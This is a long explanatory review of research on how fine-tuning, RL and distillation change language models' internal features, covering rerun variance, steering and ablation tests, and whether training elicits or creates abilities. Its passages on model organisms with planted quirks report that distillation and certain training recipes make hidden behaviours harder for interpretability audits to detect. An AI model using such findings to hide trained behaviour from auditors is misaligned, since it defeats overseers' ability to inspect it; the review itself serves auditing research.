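The SFT band comes from four reruns, and the fifth run is an earlier one. Two SFT runs differ from each other by more than half as much as either differs from the base. A researcher who compared one SFT model with the base would see about 300 replaced links and might attribute all of them to SFT, although a second run would have replaced a partly different set. Even so, SFT moved the graph clearly further from the base than the reruns differ from each other. The same was true in Llama-3.1-8B, where the reruns were at most 0.026 apart and the distances from the base were at least 0.044.

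DPO is at the edge of its band. Training for five times as many steps barely increased its distance from the base model, and the number of runs outside the band went from three to one and back to three. In another set of four DPO runs, each with the training data also shuffled differently, none were outside the band.

The DPO counts also depended on hardware. The same model gives slightly different activations on different types of GPU, and Chen and colleagues found that rebuilding a graph on another type could move it by about 0.037, as much as rerunning the training. In their first set of graphs, the number of DPO runs outside the band rose from zero to two to four as training got longer. This trend disappeared when they rebuilt all the graphs on one type of GPU, so they withdrew their claim that the effect grew steadily.

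The SFT result held in several further tests. The first SFT runs used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, here about 0.4% of the model's size. When Chen and colleagues trained all the weights instead, the distance from the base rose to at least 0.308, but the reruns were also further apart, at up to 0.126. SFT was still distinct from the variation among GRPO runs when they replaced the trained SAEs with random directions, so the result does not depend on the SAEs having found meaningful features. When they used linear CKA, every SFT run was again outside the band for that measure, while one of the five GRPO runs and none of the four DPO runs were. A band like this would help interpret scores such as the CKA of 0.9993 or above that Runwal and colleagues found after RL.

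A result outside the band shows that the pattern of active features changed, but not that the model computes its answers differently. When Chen and colleagues disrupted the layer-14 features whose links appeared only in the SFT graph, the SFT model's output changed 3.5 times as much, at the median, as when they disrupted random features. But the effect of these features, relative to that of features whose links appeared only in the base graph, was smaller in the SFT model than in the base model. If SFT had built a new mechanism from them, we would expect their relative effect to be larger in the SFT model.

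### What a few reruns can prove

The SFT runs are far outside their band, but four reruns cannot give strong statistical evidence, however large the gap. If SFT changed the graph no more than rerunning the recipe does, the base model would behave like one more rerun, so the base model and the k reruns would be k + 1 interchangeable models.

Call a model the odd one out if it is further from every other model than those models are from one another. There can be only one. If models A and B were both the odd one out, then for any third model C, A would have to be further from C than B is, and B would have to be further from C than A is. Since the models are interchangeable, each has the same chance of being the odd one out, and the k + 1 chances can't add up to more than 1. The probability that it happens to be the base model is therefore at most:

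p = 1 ÷ (k + 1)

With four reruns, the smallest possible p-value is 1/5, which is weak evidence by the usual standard of 0.05. Four reruns give six pairs, but the pairs share the same four models, so they don't lower this limit. A gap ten times larger would not lower it either. Reaching 0.05 takes 19 reruns, all outside the band. Chen and colleagues later trained 20 SFT models, and all 20 were outside the band, which gives p = 1/21.

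Comparing two recipes directly takes fewer runs. After 29 steps, all four SFT models were further from the base than all four DPO models. Eight models can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, and only two of these separate them perfectly by distance from the base, so the probability of a perfect separation by chance is 2/70, or about 0.03. This shows that the two recipes differ, but the difference may not come from the training methods themselves, because the SFT runs used 900 examples and the DPO runs 398 pairs of responses, and the SFT learning rate was ten times higher.

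Having few runs also limits what anyone can learn from released models. Tülu 3 is an openly documented series of models trained from Llama-3.1-8B with SFT, then DPO, then RL. The graph moved by 0.33 during SFT, 0.20 during DPO, and 0.04 or 0.09 during RL, depending on which of two RL models one uses. The small experiments gave the same ordering. But there is only one SFT model and one DPO model, so these stages have no rerun band. The two RL models are 0.10 apart, and even if they had come from the same recipe, two runs could not give a p-value below 1/3.

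### What a non-detection leaves open

GRPO may have changed the model's features even though all five GRPO runs were inside their band. Suppose every run replaces the same 100 links, plus another 100 that are different in each run. Each run then differs from the base by 200 links, a distance of 0.039. Any two runs also differ by 200 links, because each has 100 changes that the other lacks. The distances therefore can't distinguish the base from another rerun, although every run made the same 100 changes to it.

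If the runs had no changes in common, they would be about twice as far from one another as from the base. Real changes are not independent, because links near the 10,000 cutoff drop out easily. Still, the measured distances for GRPO are roughly equal, as in the example, so the runs may well all share a change. Chen and colleagues accept this possibility and call the result a non-detection, but they did not test whether any shared change was small enough to ignore.

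GRPO changed the model's behaviour, raising accuracy on 100 function-calling tasks from 53% to about 89%. SFT's rise to 64% was small enough to be chance. Chen and colleagues measured the graphs on general text, so their results don't establish that GRPO changed behaviour without changing the internals. When they repeated the measurement on function-calling prompts, the reruns varied so much that even SFT's effect was not detectable. They also tested only short RL runs on a small model, so longer training on mathematics could have a larger effect.

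The result makes the small RL differences in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* harder to interpret. The paper reports that SFT changes features more than RL does, which agrees with the direction of the other evidence. But it compares only one SFT run and one RL run of each model, and doesn't measure how much repeated runs differ. Some features that seemed specific to RL might not appear if the researchers trained the RL model again.

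### An RL signature that was already in the base

Another mistake is to study only the trained model. In the GRPO model's graph, the top 1% of active layer-22 features receive 42.9% of the total link weight. Shuffling the weights among the links lowers that share to about 33%, so the concentration is far too strong to be chance. Someone who studied only this model might conclude that RL concentrates activity in a few features.

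The base model, which has had no RL, has a share of 42.7%, and its 32 most heavily linked features are almost all the same as the GRPO-trained model's. The shuffling test shows that the concentration is real, but can't show where the concentration came from. Only the difference of 0.2 points could be credited to GRPO. Chen and colleagues found a similar concentration in the base version of Gemma 2 2B.

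They made a related mistake themselves in an early draft, which reported that concentration increases with model size. They had calculated the share of the weight received by the top 1% of the whole dictionary, including inactive features. The larger model's dictionary was twice as big, so its top 1% contained 655 features instead of 328 and received more of the weight. The trend disappeared once they used a measure that did not depend on dictionary size.

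### Readable traces of narrow training

The SFT runs in this experiment used only 900 examples, all about calling functions. Training on such a narrow subject can change a model's activations in a distinctive way. Researchers showed this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* by studying 33 *model organisms*, which are models deliberately trained to have a known, unusual behaviour. Some had learned false facts about baking, some gave bad medical advice, and one had learned a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers.

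The researchers ran each model and its original on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens. They then translated these averages into words, using a prompt that leads the model to name whatever an inserted activation represents. For the cat-loving model, the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". They also added the differences to the model's activations while it answered ordinary questions, which made its answers resemble the training data.

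An AI agent with this information, and permission to send five prompts to the models, identified the general purpose of the training in 91% of cases. An agent that could only chat with the models did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 prompts.

The researchers suspected overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by assuming that all text is about baking. To test this, they took the part of each trained model's activations that lay along the average difference and replaced it with the corresponding part from the base model. The models became worse at predicting their training data, as expected. The Qwen and Llama models also became better at predicting ordinary web text, but the Gemma model did not.

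Mixing ordinary text into the training data largely removed the traces. The researchers had trained their false-fact models on 40,000 documents, and adding 4,000 web texts weakened the traces considerably. With 40,000 web texts, the agents could then identify only the general topic, on average. The Llama model also learned the false facts less well from the mixed data, as did the other two models to a lesser degree. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few traces or none.

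Chen and colleagues accept that their SFT signature may be a trace of this kind. If so, the signature is reproducible because every run used the same 900 examples, and SFT on more varied data might leave a much weaker signature. They have not yet tested this by adding general text to the training data.

### The same behaviour from different recipes

A tool's ability to find a trained behaviour also depends on how the model acquired it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 model organisms from two models with about a billion weights each, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B. Each organism had one of three harmless quirks: treating false claims about cakes as true, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in conversations about the military.

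Each quirk was trained in seven ways. Six added the quirk to a finished chat model, using SFT on conversations, SFT on documents or DPO, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh repeated the whole DPO stage of OLMo's training after part of the original data had been rewritten or added to, so that the quirk arose during ordinary chat training. The seventh is closer to how a developer might produce an unwanted behaviour by accident.

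A stronger quirk is probably easier to find, so Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training until the versions of a quirk appeared about equally often in relevant conversations. Most versions appeared at a rate within 6 percentage points of that of the version from the full DPO stage. The team then tried four tools, including steering and an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

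The results varied widely, even between models that behaved alike. Versions from the full DPO stage were usually among the hardest to read. Otherwise, the ranking of training methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the starting model. Generating new training data for the submarine quirk made it harder to detect, even though the training method and the behaviour stayed the same.

Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably hide the quirks either. In eight comparisons using the activation oracle, it made two quirks harder to find, made two easier and left four about the same. This conflicts with the earlier result, possibly because Szablewski and colleagues kept the strength of the behaviour constant. In the earlier experiments, mixing also weakened the false beliefs, especially in the Llama model, which could account for some of the lost traces. But the studies also used different data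 and tools, so this is only one possible explanation.

They checked whether random variation could explain their results by retraining the cake models with the training data in two other orders. The scores barely changed, and the differences between training methods were much larger. However, they ran this check only for the cake quirk, which the tools rarely detected, so the scores had little room to vary.

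Distillation made the quirks much harder to find. Szablewski and colleagues trained student models on conversations written by the model organisms, again matching how often the quirk appeared. The activation oracle identified the quirk 16% of the time in these students, compared with 41% in directly trained models. When the teacher had learned the quirk through DPO, the rate was only 6%. The researchers suggest that the original training data had an unnatural style that left its own traces, whereas the students learned the quirk from a teacher's ordinary answers. Every student had a different base model from its teacher, so these results do not show how easily the oracle would identify a quirk if the two shared a base.

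## Adding and removing features to test what training changed

Most of the comparisons so far can't show whether a difference between two models affects what they do. To find out, researchers alter a model's activations while it runs and see whether its behaviour changes.

*Steering* adds a feature's direction to the activations. If adding the features that RL strengthened makes the original model behave like the RL model, those features are *sufficient* for the behaviour. *Ablation* removes features, for example by setting their strengths to zero. If the RL model then loses the behaviour, the features are *necessary*. Features can pass one test and fail the other. For example, if either of two features can trigger a refusal, adding one is sufficient, but after removing it the model still refuses if the other is active.

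Both tests need controls, because a large enough change to a model's activations in any direction disrupts the model. Researchers therefore have to show that random directions or features have less effect than the ones being tested. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* did not report this control.

Two studies from 2024 suggested that fine-tuning mostly builds on what a model already has. Prakash and colleagues found that it reinforced existing mechanisms, and Jain and colleagues found that it added simple wrappers around existing abilities (both as summarised by Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026, in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*). Newer studies examine whether the same is true of RL and reasoning distillation.

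### One dictionary for every checkpoint

Because separately trained SAEs are hard to compare, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, use a single one for every checkpoint, a method they call *Fixed-SAE Track*. They train it on pooled activations from the starting model and all its RL checkpoints, then apply it unchanged to each one. Every feature keeps the same direction throughout, so they can measure its *drift*:

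drift = average strength after RL − average strength before RL

Their main experiment used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics for 600 steps. The paper calls this starting model the base, although it is already a chat model. About ten of the SAE's 12,288 features changed substantially. The changes were concentrated late in the network. The largest drift was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27 of 28.

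The features that RL strengthened were active on arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks, the start of a new step and the markers around typeset formulas. The features it weakened were active on connecting text and on the objects and units in a problem. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps. Du and colleagues found similar formatting features among the most strengthened in models with 3 and 7 billion weights.

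The SAE leaves about 52% of the variance in the activations unexplained, so RL may also have changed things the SAE can't represent. Du and colleagues trained it on activations from the last token of each prompt, before the model had written any reasoning.

### Better answers or better formatting

The RL reward required a correct number inside an answer tag or a box, so a model could increase its reward by solving more problems or simply by formatting its answers properly. Du and colleagues used three measures to separate these two effects. *Strict* accuracy, like the reward, requires an answer to be both correct and properly formatted. *Lenient* accuracy ignores the format. The third measure is the share of responses with a properly formatted answer, whether or not it is correct. Strict accuracy is roughly the product of the other two.

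They then added the strengthened features to the starting model at layer 27, at several doses.

| Model | Strict | Lenient | Answer marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
| Steered, dose 5 | 0.075 | 0.250 | 0.317 |
| Steered, dose 10 | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| Steered, dose 20 | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.033 |
| After RL | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |

At dose 10 the steered model matched the RL model on all three measures, and random directions had no similar peak. The features are therefore sufficient for most of what this short RL run achieved, which was mainly to make the model mark its answers. The paper's confidence intervals fit a test of 120 problems. If so, RL raised the number of strictly correct answers from 6 to 21, but the number of leniently correct ones only from 33 to 37. (The abstract puts the share of RL's gain that steering recovers at around 80%, but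 the strict scores in the table give 114%.)

Worked examples in the prompt can have a similar effect. In a separate evaluation, they raised the untrained model's score on GSM8K from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost equal to the RL model's 76.0%. On the harder MATH500, they raised the score from 36.0% to 45.2%, well short of the RL model's 61.4%. Formatting and prompting may therefore explain most of the gain on easy problems and much less of it on hard ones.

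Du and colleagues also looked for features involved in the arithmetic itself. Removing a small set of them from the RL model cut lenient accuracy on GSM8K from 0.358 to 0.242, while removing a set of formatting features changed it by at most 0.008. Forcing the arithmetic features to be active in the starting model raised accuracy by only 0.06, compared with about 0.34 from RL. The features are therefore necessary for the RL model's arithmetic but far from sufficient. Their activity fades during a response in the starting model but persists in the RL model, so RL may have changed whatever keeps them active. The researchers could show this only in the smallest model, because the ablations in the larger two were inconclusive.

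One test of whether RL had made new problems solvable used 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had answered wrongly and its RL-trained version had answered correctly. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the original model solved all 29 at least once. However, these problems were fairly easy for it, with an average of 23.5% of attempts correct. Almost any further training might correct some wrong answers on problems like these, so the test provides little evidence about problems the original model almost never solves.

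Longer training seemed to improve reasoning. Du and colleagues noticed that progress had stalled because their learning rate was falling, so they trained for another 2,000 steps at a constant rate. Lenient accuracy rose from 0.300 to 0.408, and the model marked 98% of its answers. If this test also had 120 problems, the gain is 13 problems, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

### Adding a learned difference to the base model

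Hu and colleagues studied reasoning distillation by modelling what training changed in the computation of the MLPs. They kept the base model's MLP in every layer and trained a small network, a *transcoder adapter*, to supply the difference between its output and the reasoning model's. If h is the residual stream entering a layer, the combined model computes:

u = h + attention(h), using the reasoning model's attention

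next h = u + MLP(u) + T(u), using the base model's MLP

T is the adapter. Like an SAE, it adds up feature directions dⱼ, each multiplied by a strength that is usually zero:

T(u) = Σ max(0, eⱼ · u + cⱼ) dⱼ + b

Training adjusts only the adapters, rewarding them for matching the reasoning model's activations and predictions and penalising active features. By construction, every feature in an adapter describes part of the difference between the two models, so researchers don't need to separate shared features from exclusive ones, as they do with a crosscoder. But a feature may describe a trivial change, such as a slight change in the direction of the base MLP's output.

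Hu and colleagues trained adapters for two pairs of models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and Qwen2.5-32B with QwQ-32B, a Qwen reasoning model trained with SFT and then RL. As a control, they combined the reasoning model's attention with the base model's MLPs, without an adapter. For the 7B pair, this control's most likely next token differed from the distilled model's 28.5% of the time. Adding an adapter that averaged 0.1 active features per token reduced this to 13.6%, and one that averaged about 10 reduced it to 9.2%.

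The control also wrote short answers, averaging about 1,200 tokens over four reasoning tests, and scored 29%. With an adapter that had 1.4 active features on average, responses averaged about 7,200 tokens and the score was 55%. The attention changes therefore don't produce long reasoning by themselves, but they may still be necessary, because every combined model included them.

The researchers then had a language model sort the 7B adapter's features into classes by the text that activates them. Most had no obvious connection to reasoning. The table shows the effect of removing each class.

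| Class of feature | Share of features | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General language | about 48% | −2.7 | −2,240 |
| Mathematics, science and code | about 37% | −1.7 | −1,186 |
| Reasoning behaviour | about 9% | −2.9 | −4,422 |

Removing the reasoning features reduced accuracy slightly more than removing either the language features or the subject features, although both of those classes are much larger. Hu and colleagues emphasise, however, that language and subject features affect accuracy more, relative to their effect on length, than reasoning features do.

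### Why a distilled model writes "Wait"

Reasoning models often interrupt themselves with words such as "Wait" or "Hmm", which can look as if they have noticed a mistake. Hu and colleagues examined one case in which the distilled model's most likely next word was "Wait" even though it had correctly worked out that the answer was 70. They traced this prediction with an *attribution graph*, which estimates how much each feature and earlier token contributed to a prediction.

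The main contributions came from adapter features that promote hesitation words. These features depended on others that are active only on the prompt's formatting tokens, and otherwise drew directly on the base model's computation. In the graph, the answer itself made no meaningful contribution, and no adapter feature seemed to check it. Training appears to have taught the model to hesitate in response to signals the base model already computed. The method doesn't explain what the base MLPs do, so those signals might include some kind of check.

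The two kinds of hesitation features total 5,623, or about 2.5% of the adapter's features. Removing them reduced the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per thousand tokens and more than halved the length of responses. Accuracy did not fall on three of the four benchmarks, but it fell from 26% to 20% on problems from the 2025 AIME. Adding only these features to the control restored the full rate of "wait" and about three quarters of the length. Either kind alone had little effect, and removing or adding 50,000 random features had less effect than removing or adding these 5,623. The hesitation features therefore pass both the removal and addition tests, although whether adding them is sufficient depends on the distilled model's attention.

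An adapter is only an approximation, so the researchers also suppressed the same features in the distilled model itself. Its responses became shorter too, and its accuracy fell somewhat more.

In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) used a crosscoder to find the 50 features that most promote "wait" in a distilled Llama model and the 50 that most suppress it. Some of the suppressing features made the model return to an earlier step or express uncertainty, so a model can reconsider its work without writing "wait". Steering with each of four features on 100 mathematics problems lengthened responses by 21% to 45%. Accuracy stayed within three points of its original 81% for three of the features and fell to 61% for the fourth. Longer reasoning is therefore not necessarily more accurate, and an auditor shouldn't treat visible hesitation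 as evidence that a model has checked its answer.

### One feature for calling tools

*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare et al., 2026) compares Qwen2.5-3B with a version that other researchers had trained by RL to call software tools. The study used a dedicated feature crosscoder, which reserves some features for each model, and amplified those reserved for the RL model while it answered. Amplifying just one of them, at layer 13 of 36, raised the share of responses that named an available tool by 65 percentage points (95% confidence interval 48 to 82, based on 40 prompts). An ordinary crosscoder gave a similar gain of 70 points but needed 33 features.

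This is weaker evidence about what RL added than the title suggests. Shportko and colleagues steered the RL model, not the base model, so they showed that the feature can increase tool calls in a model already trained to make them. Before any intervention, that model was correct on only 19% of prompts. Replacing its activations with a crosscoder's reconstruction was alone enough to raise this to 50%, averaged over 48 crosscoders, so the model could do better than it did under this prompt.

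The scoring also counts a tool call as a success even where asking a question might be better. In the paper's example, the RL model treated the request as unclear and asked for details. With the feature amplified, it made up a request to split a list of numbers and called the tool to do it, which was scored as a success. The feature responds to the markers around tool calls, so it may control whether the model makes a call more than whether the call makes sense. Shportko and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the tendency to call tools, and they do not claim that the base model lacks the ability.

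### Does training elicit ability or create it?

These studies bear on a dispute about whether reasoning training gives a model new abilities or makes it more reliable at using the ones it has. If RL only brings out abilities the base model already has, auditors could find dangerous ones by carefully testing the base model before anyone trains it further.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that current RL mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. Their main measure is *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving a problem is:

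pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model solves problem A 2% of the time and problem B 1% of the time. Its average pass@1 is 1.5%, but with 256 attempts it solves A 99% of the time and B 92% of the time. RL then raises A to 50% and reduces B to zero. Average pass@1 rises to 25%, but pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%, because the model can no longer solve B.

Yue and colleagues compared base and RL-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion weights and of Llama 3.1 8B. The RL-tuned models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one test, a 32-billion-weight base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

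A model given many attempts can reach a correct answer by guessing, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the RL model for 23 of 25. On AIME, which is harder, the counts were 5 of 6 for the base model and 4 of 6 for the RL model. Coding problems, where a guess is unlikely to pass all the tests, showed a similar pattern.

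*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains why ordinary RL might have this limit. If every response in a GRPO group is wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. With 16 responses per group and a success rate of one in a thousand, all the responses are wrong 98% of the time.

Cai and colleagues tried to overcome this in three rounds. In each, they found problems that the model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts, fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and then applied GRPO. Across five Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. This shows that training built around RL can extend the range of problems a model solves, but the teacher's solutions may have supplied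 the new ideas.

They also cite two replies to Yue and colleagues that do not depend on a teacher. Wen and colleagues (2025) found that RL does encourage correct reasoning when the measure assesses both the reasoning and the answer. ProRL reported that longer, carefully controlled RL can expand the set of problems a model solves.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as having an ability. If RL raises a success rate from one in 100,000 to one in two, the ability will almost certainly look new when the base model gets 256 attempts, but not when it gets a million. As Yue and colleagues acknowledge, even random text would eventually contain a correct solution. For safety, the useful question is whether a base model could do something dangerous within the number of attempts an attacker or auditor could realistically make.

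### Steering base models to reason

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) examined the models' internals. They suspected that a base model can already perform individual reasoning steps, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal, and that training teaches it when to use them.

For each reasoning model, they trained a very small SAE that sorted its sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of step. For each kind, they then found a vector that pushes the base model towards the token the reasoning model would choose. To answer a question, both models read the text written so far. Where they agree on the next token, the base model writes it. Where they disagree, the reasoning model's activations determine the kind of step, and the researchers add the matching vector to the base model before it writes the token. They measured how much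 of the gap this closed:

recovery = (steered base − base) ÷ (reasoning model − base)

For four models trained by RL alone, recovery averaged 76% over three mathematics tests, with steering at only 5% to 12% of tokens. For four distilled models, the paper gives an average of 11%, although its figures for all three tests average about 8%. The fairest comparison is between three reasoning models with the same base, Qwen2.5-32B, and similar scores:

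| Reasoning model | Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | Other mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | RL | 94% | 60% | 49% |
| QwQ-32B | SFT, then RL | 29% | 14% | 16% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 32% | 15% | 13% |

The smaller models are harder to compare because the distilled and RL models started from different base models. At 1.5 billion parameters, for example, the distilled model started from a mathematics model that scored 67% on MATH500 without steering, while the RL model started from a general model that scored 39%.

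Controls on two of the RL models support the method. Choosing the kind of step at random cut recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%, and steering with random vectors made the base model perform worse than no steering. But the reasoning model runs throughout and indicates where the base model needs help and what kind. The experiment therefore shows that the base model can carry out many of the steps with guidance, but it doesn't show that the base model could solve the problems alone.

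Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL teaches a model when to use existing mechanisms, whereas distillation also adds or changes mechanisms. This fits earlier evidence that training on another model's text changes a model more than training on its own text. But they acknowledge that recovery may be low for distilled models because their method failed to find the right vectors.

Distilled models also reuse parts of their base models. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied *backtracking*, where a model abandons one approach and tries another. They ran the Llama 3.1 8B base model on reasoning written by its distilled descendant, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They averaged the base model's activations from shortly before the descendant backtracked, and subtracted the base model's average activation over all the reasoning.

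Adding the resulting direction to the distilled model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often. Neither this direction nor one derived from the distilled model had this effect on the base model. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. The base model therefore already had the signal, but only the distilled model responded to it by backtracking. The signal is only part of the mechanism, because it was often present without backtracking and sometimes absent when backtracking occurred. Ward and colleagues tested only this pair of models, but Hu and colleagues' results on hesitation in a Qwen model agree with theirs.

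Checking a base model for a feature could miss a change like this. An auditor who found the same direction in both models might conclude that nothing had changed, even though later layers now used it differently.

The new response may not take much training. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 examples of R1's reasoning while allowing each weight matrix W only the smallest possible kind of LoRA change:

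output = Wx + (a · x)b

Each addition computes one number, a · x, from the input x and adds a single direction b, multiplied by that number, to the output. The trainable numbers in these additions total less than 0.03% of the model's weight count, yet training them recovered 73% to 90% of the improvement from training all the weights. On the AIME, accuracy rose from 23% to 50%, compared with 60% for full training. Removing the changes to the MLPs hurt performance more than removing the changes to attention.

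A change this small could hardly contain much new knowledge, which suggests that the starting model already had much of the ability. But that model had been through chat training, and a small change can still make a model do something it could not do before. The researchers also tried steering the model with the learned directions, but the results were inconclusive.

*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) models reasoning as movement between a few hidden states. It reports that fine-tuning reorganises these movements as a whole, in models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. Transplanting the new pattern into base models improved their performance on hard problems. This is consistent with the idea that the base model could already carry out the individual steps, because fine-tuning may have changed when and in what order the model uses them.

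The evidence that training mainly elicits existing ability comes mostly from fairly short RL runs on mathematics and code, and from problems that the starting model sometimes solves. The evidence that training adds ability comes from longer RL runs, from RL combined with a teacher's solutions, and from distillation. Yue and colleagues also found that distillation can extend the range of problems a model solves. All these experiments used models with at most 32 billion weights, so the results may not hold for much larger models and longer RL runs.

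An auditor could therefore sample a base model hundreds of times, and try worked examples in the prompt, to estimate what a short RL run might bring out. That estimate could be far too low for a distilled model, because its teacher may have had abilities the base model lacked.

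## What a distilled student shares with its teacher and with its own base

A distilled model gets its starting weights from one model and its training signal from another. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and learned from text that R1 generated, so its internal representations could resemble those of either model. How closely they resemble each depends partly on what the training loss makes the student match.

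### Four kinds of distillation

The distilled models described so far learned from their teacher's *text*. For a prompt x and a response y that the teacher wrote, the loss is:

loss = −Σ ln p(student gives yₜ, after x and the earlier tokens of y)

The distillation loss depends only on the probability the student gives to each token of the teacher's text, so the developer needs no access to the teacher's internals, and the two models can have different sizes and vocabularies.

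Another method trains the student to match the teacher's *output probabilities*. Suppose the teacher assigns probabilities of 70% to "so", 20% to "but" and 10% to "wait" as the next token. A written response contains only one of these words, but the student learns from all three probabilities because the loss is the KL divergence between the teacher's probabilities and its own, summed over the text. Both models must tokenize text the same way, so developers usually choose a teacher and student from the same family, as Swift and Psounis (2026) note in *RAPID*.

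Both losses constrain the student's activations only through its outputs. Suppose a model computes its output as Wh from an activation h. If we replace every h with Rh, where R is a rotation, and replace W with WRᵀ, the output is still (WRᵀ)(Rh) = Wh. The loss is unchanged, but a probe trained on the original activations may fail on the rotated ones.

*Activation matching* adds a penalty on the distance between the student's and the teacher's activations at chosen layers. It constrains the internals directly, but only at those layers and on the training text. It can also miss small signals, as CKA does. In the four-prompt example, a student with all-zero activations would have a squared error of 101 per prompt. Learning the topic number alone would cut this to 1, so the harm number accounts for less than 1% of the original error.

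In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the responses and the teacher scores them, usually by comparing the two models' probabilities for each token. This constrains the student's outputs on text it writes itself, including its mistakes, but constrains its internals no more than output matching does. If Shenfeld and colleagues are right that training a model on its own text changes it less, on-policy distillation should usually keep a student closer to its base than training on the teacher's text does. The teacher's scores could still move the student far from its base over many training steps.

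### A student with half its teacher's layers

*What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) compares the 12-layer GPT-2 with its six-layer student, DistilGPT-2. The student's developers copied every other layer of GPT-2, then trained the copy to predict text and match GPT-2's output probabilities. DistilGPT-2 therefore started with weights from its teacher, unlike R1's Qwen students.

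The two models have different numbers of layers, so there is no single right way to pair the layers. Faumi and Sumanathilaka ran both models on 1,000 short stories and computed CKA first between layers with the same index, then between layers at the same relative depth.

| Part of the student | CKA, same layer number | CKA, same relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.9998 | 0.9998 |
| Middle | 0.908 | 0.967 |
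| Late | 0.314 | 0.790 |

The score for the student's late layers more than doubles when they are compared with the teacher's late layers instead of the layers with the same numbers. The last layer of each model prepares a prediction, but the teacher's layer with the same number as the student's last layer is only halfway through the network. A low score between layers with the same number may therefore mean only that the student does the same computation in fewer layers.

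They then tested two tasks for which other researchers had mapped GPT-2's circuits. In one, the model is given a text such as "Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a ball to" and should continue with "Anna". GPT-2 ranked the right name above the wrong one 94.8% of the time, and DistilGPT-2 only 35.2%. Guessing would give 50%, so the student systematically ranked the wrong name higher, perhaps because that name appears twice. GPT-2 relies on "name-mover" heads, which attend to the right name and copy it. Some heads in DistilGPT-2 had similar attention patterns, with correlations of up to 0.78, but none picked out the right name.

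The other task uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be above 32. DistilGPT-2 gave valid endings a total probability of 0.750, compared with GPT-2's 0.855. GPT-2's main comparison head is in layer 9, and a head in DistilGPT-2's layer 4 had almost the same attention pattern, with an average correlation of 0.945.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that a circuit survives distillation if its steps fit into the student's smaller number of layers, and that training moved the comparison head from layer 9 to layer 4. A simpler explanation is that training kept a head that was already in layer 4, since DistilGPT-2 started with copies of GPT-2's layers. The student's layer 4 is at the same relative depth as the teacher's layer 9, and the head has the same position within its layer in both models. Some name-mover heads may also have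 been copied under new layer numbers. If so, the circuit broke for some reason other than having too few layers.

One student kept one of its teacher's circuits and lost another, and neither its CKA scores on stories nor its fluent text would have shown which one it lost.

### Matching activations directly

A teacher's activations are usually longer than its student's, so activation matching needs a *projector*, a matrix that converts one length to the other. Most developers train a projector P along with the student and discard it afterwards. Swift and Psounis instead use a fixed random matrix H to compress the teacher's activations:

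learned projector: loss = ‖P a(student) − a(teacher)‖² ÷ length of the teacher's activation

random projector: loss = ‖a(student) − H a(teacher)‖² ÷ length of the student's activation

A learned projector, P, can reduce the loss by compensating for errors in the student. If the student represents a signal at a tenth of the right strength, P can multiply it by ten. The loss is then zero, but the developer throws P away and keeps a student with the weak signal. A fixed projector can't compensate in this way, although it does distort the teacher's geometry. Swift and Psounis calculate that, with 99% confidence, compressing 40,000 activations to 640 numbers each keeps the distance between any two at 71.5% to 122% of its original size. They count one activation per training text, and the guarantee would be looser if they counted one per token.

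They distilled Gemma 3 4B into a 270-million-weight Gemma and Qwen2.5-3B into a 0.5-billion-weight Qwen, and compared students with teachers on 500 mathematics problems. These are the average scores when each student layer is compared with the teacher layers used in training:

| Pair | CKA, learned | CKA, random | RSA, learned | RSA, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.379 | 0.374 | 0.475 | 0.506 |
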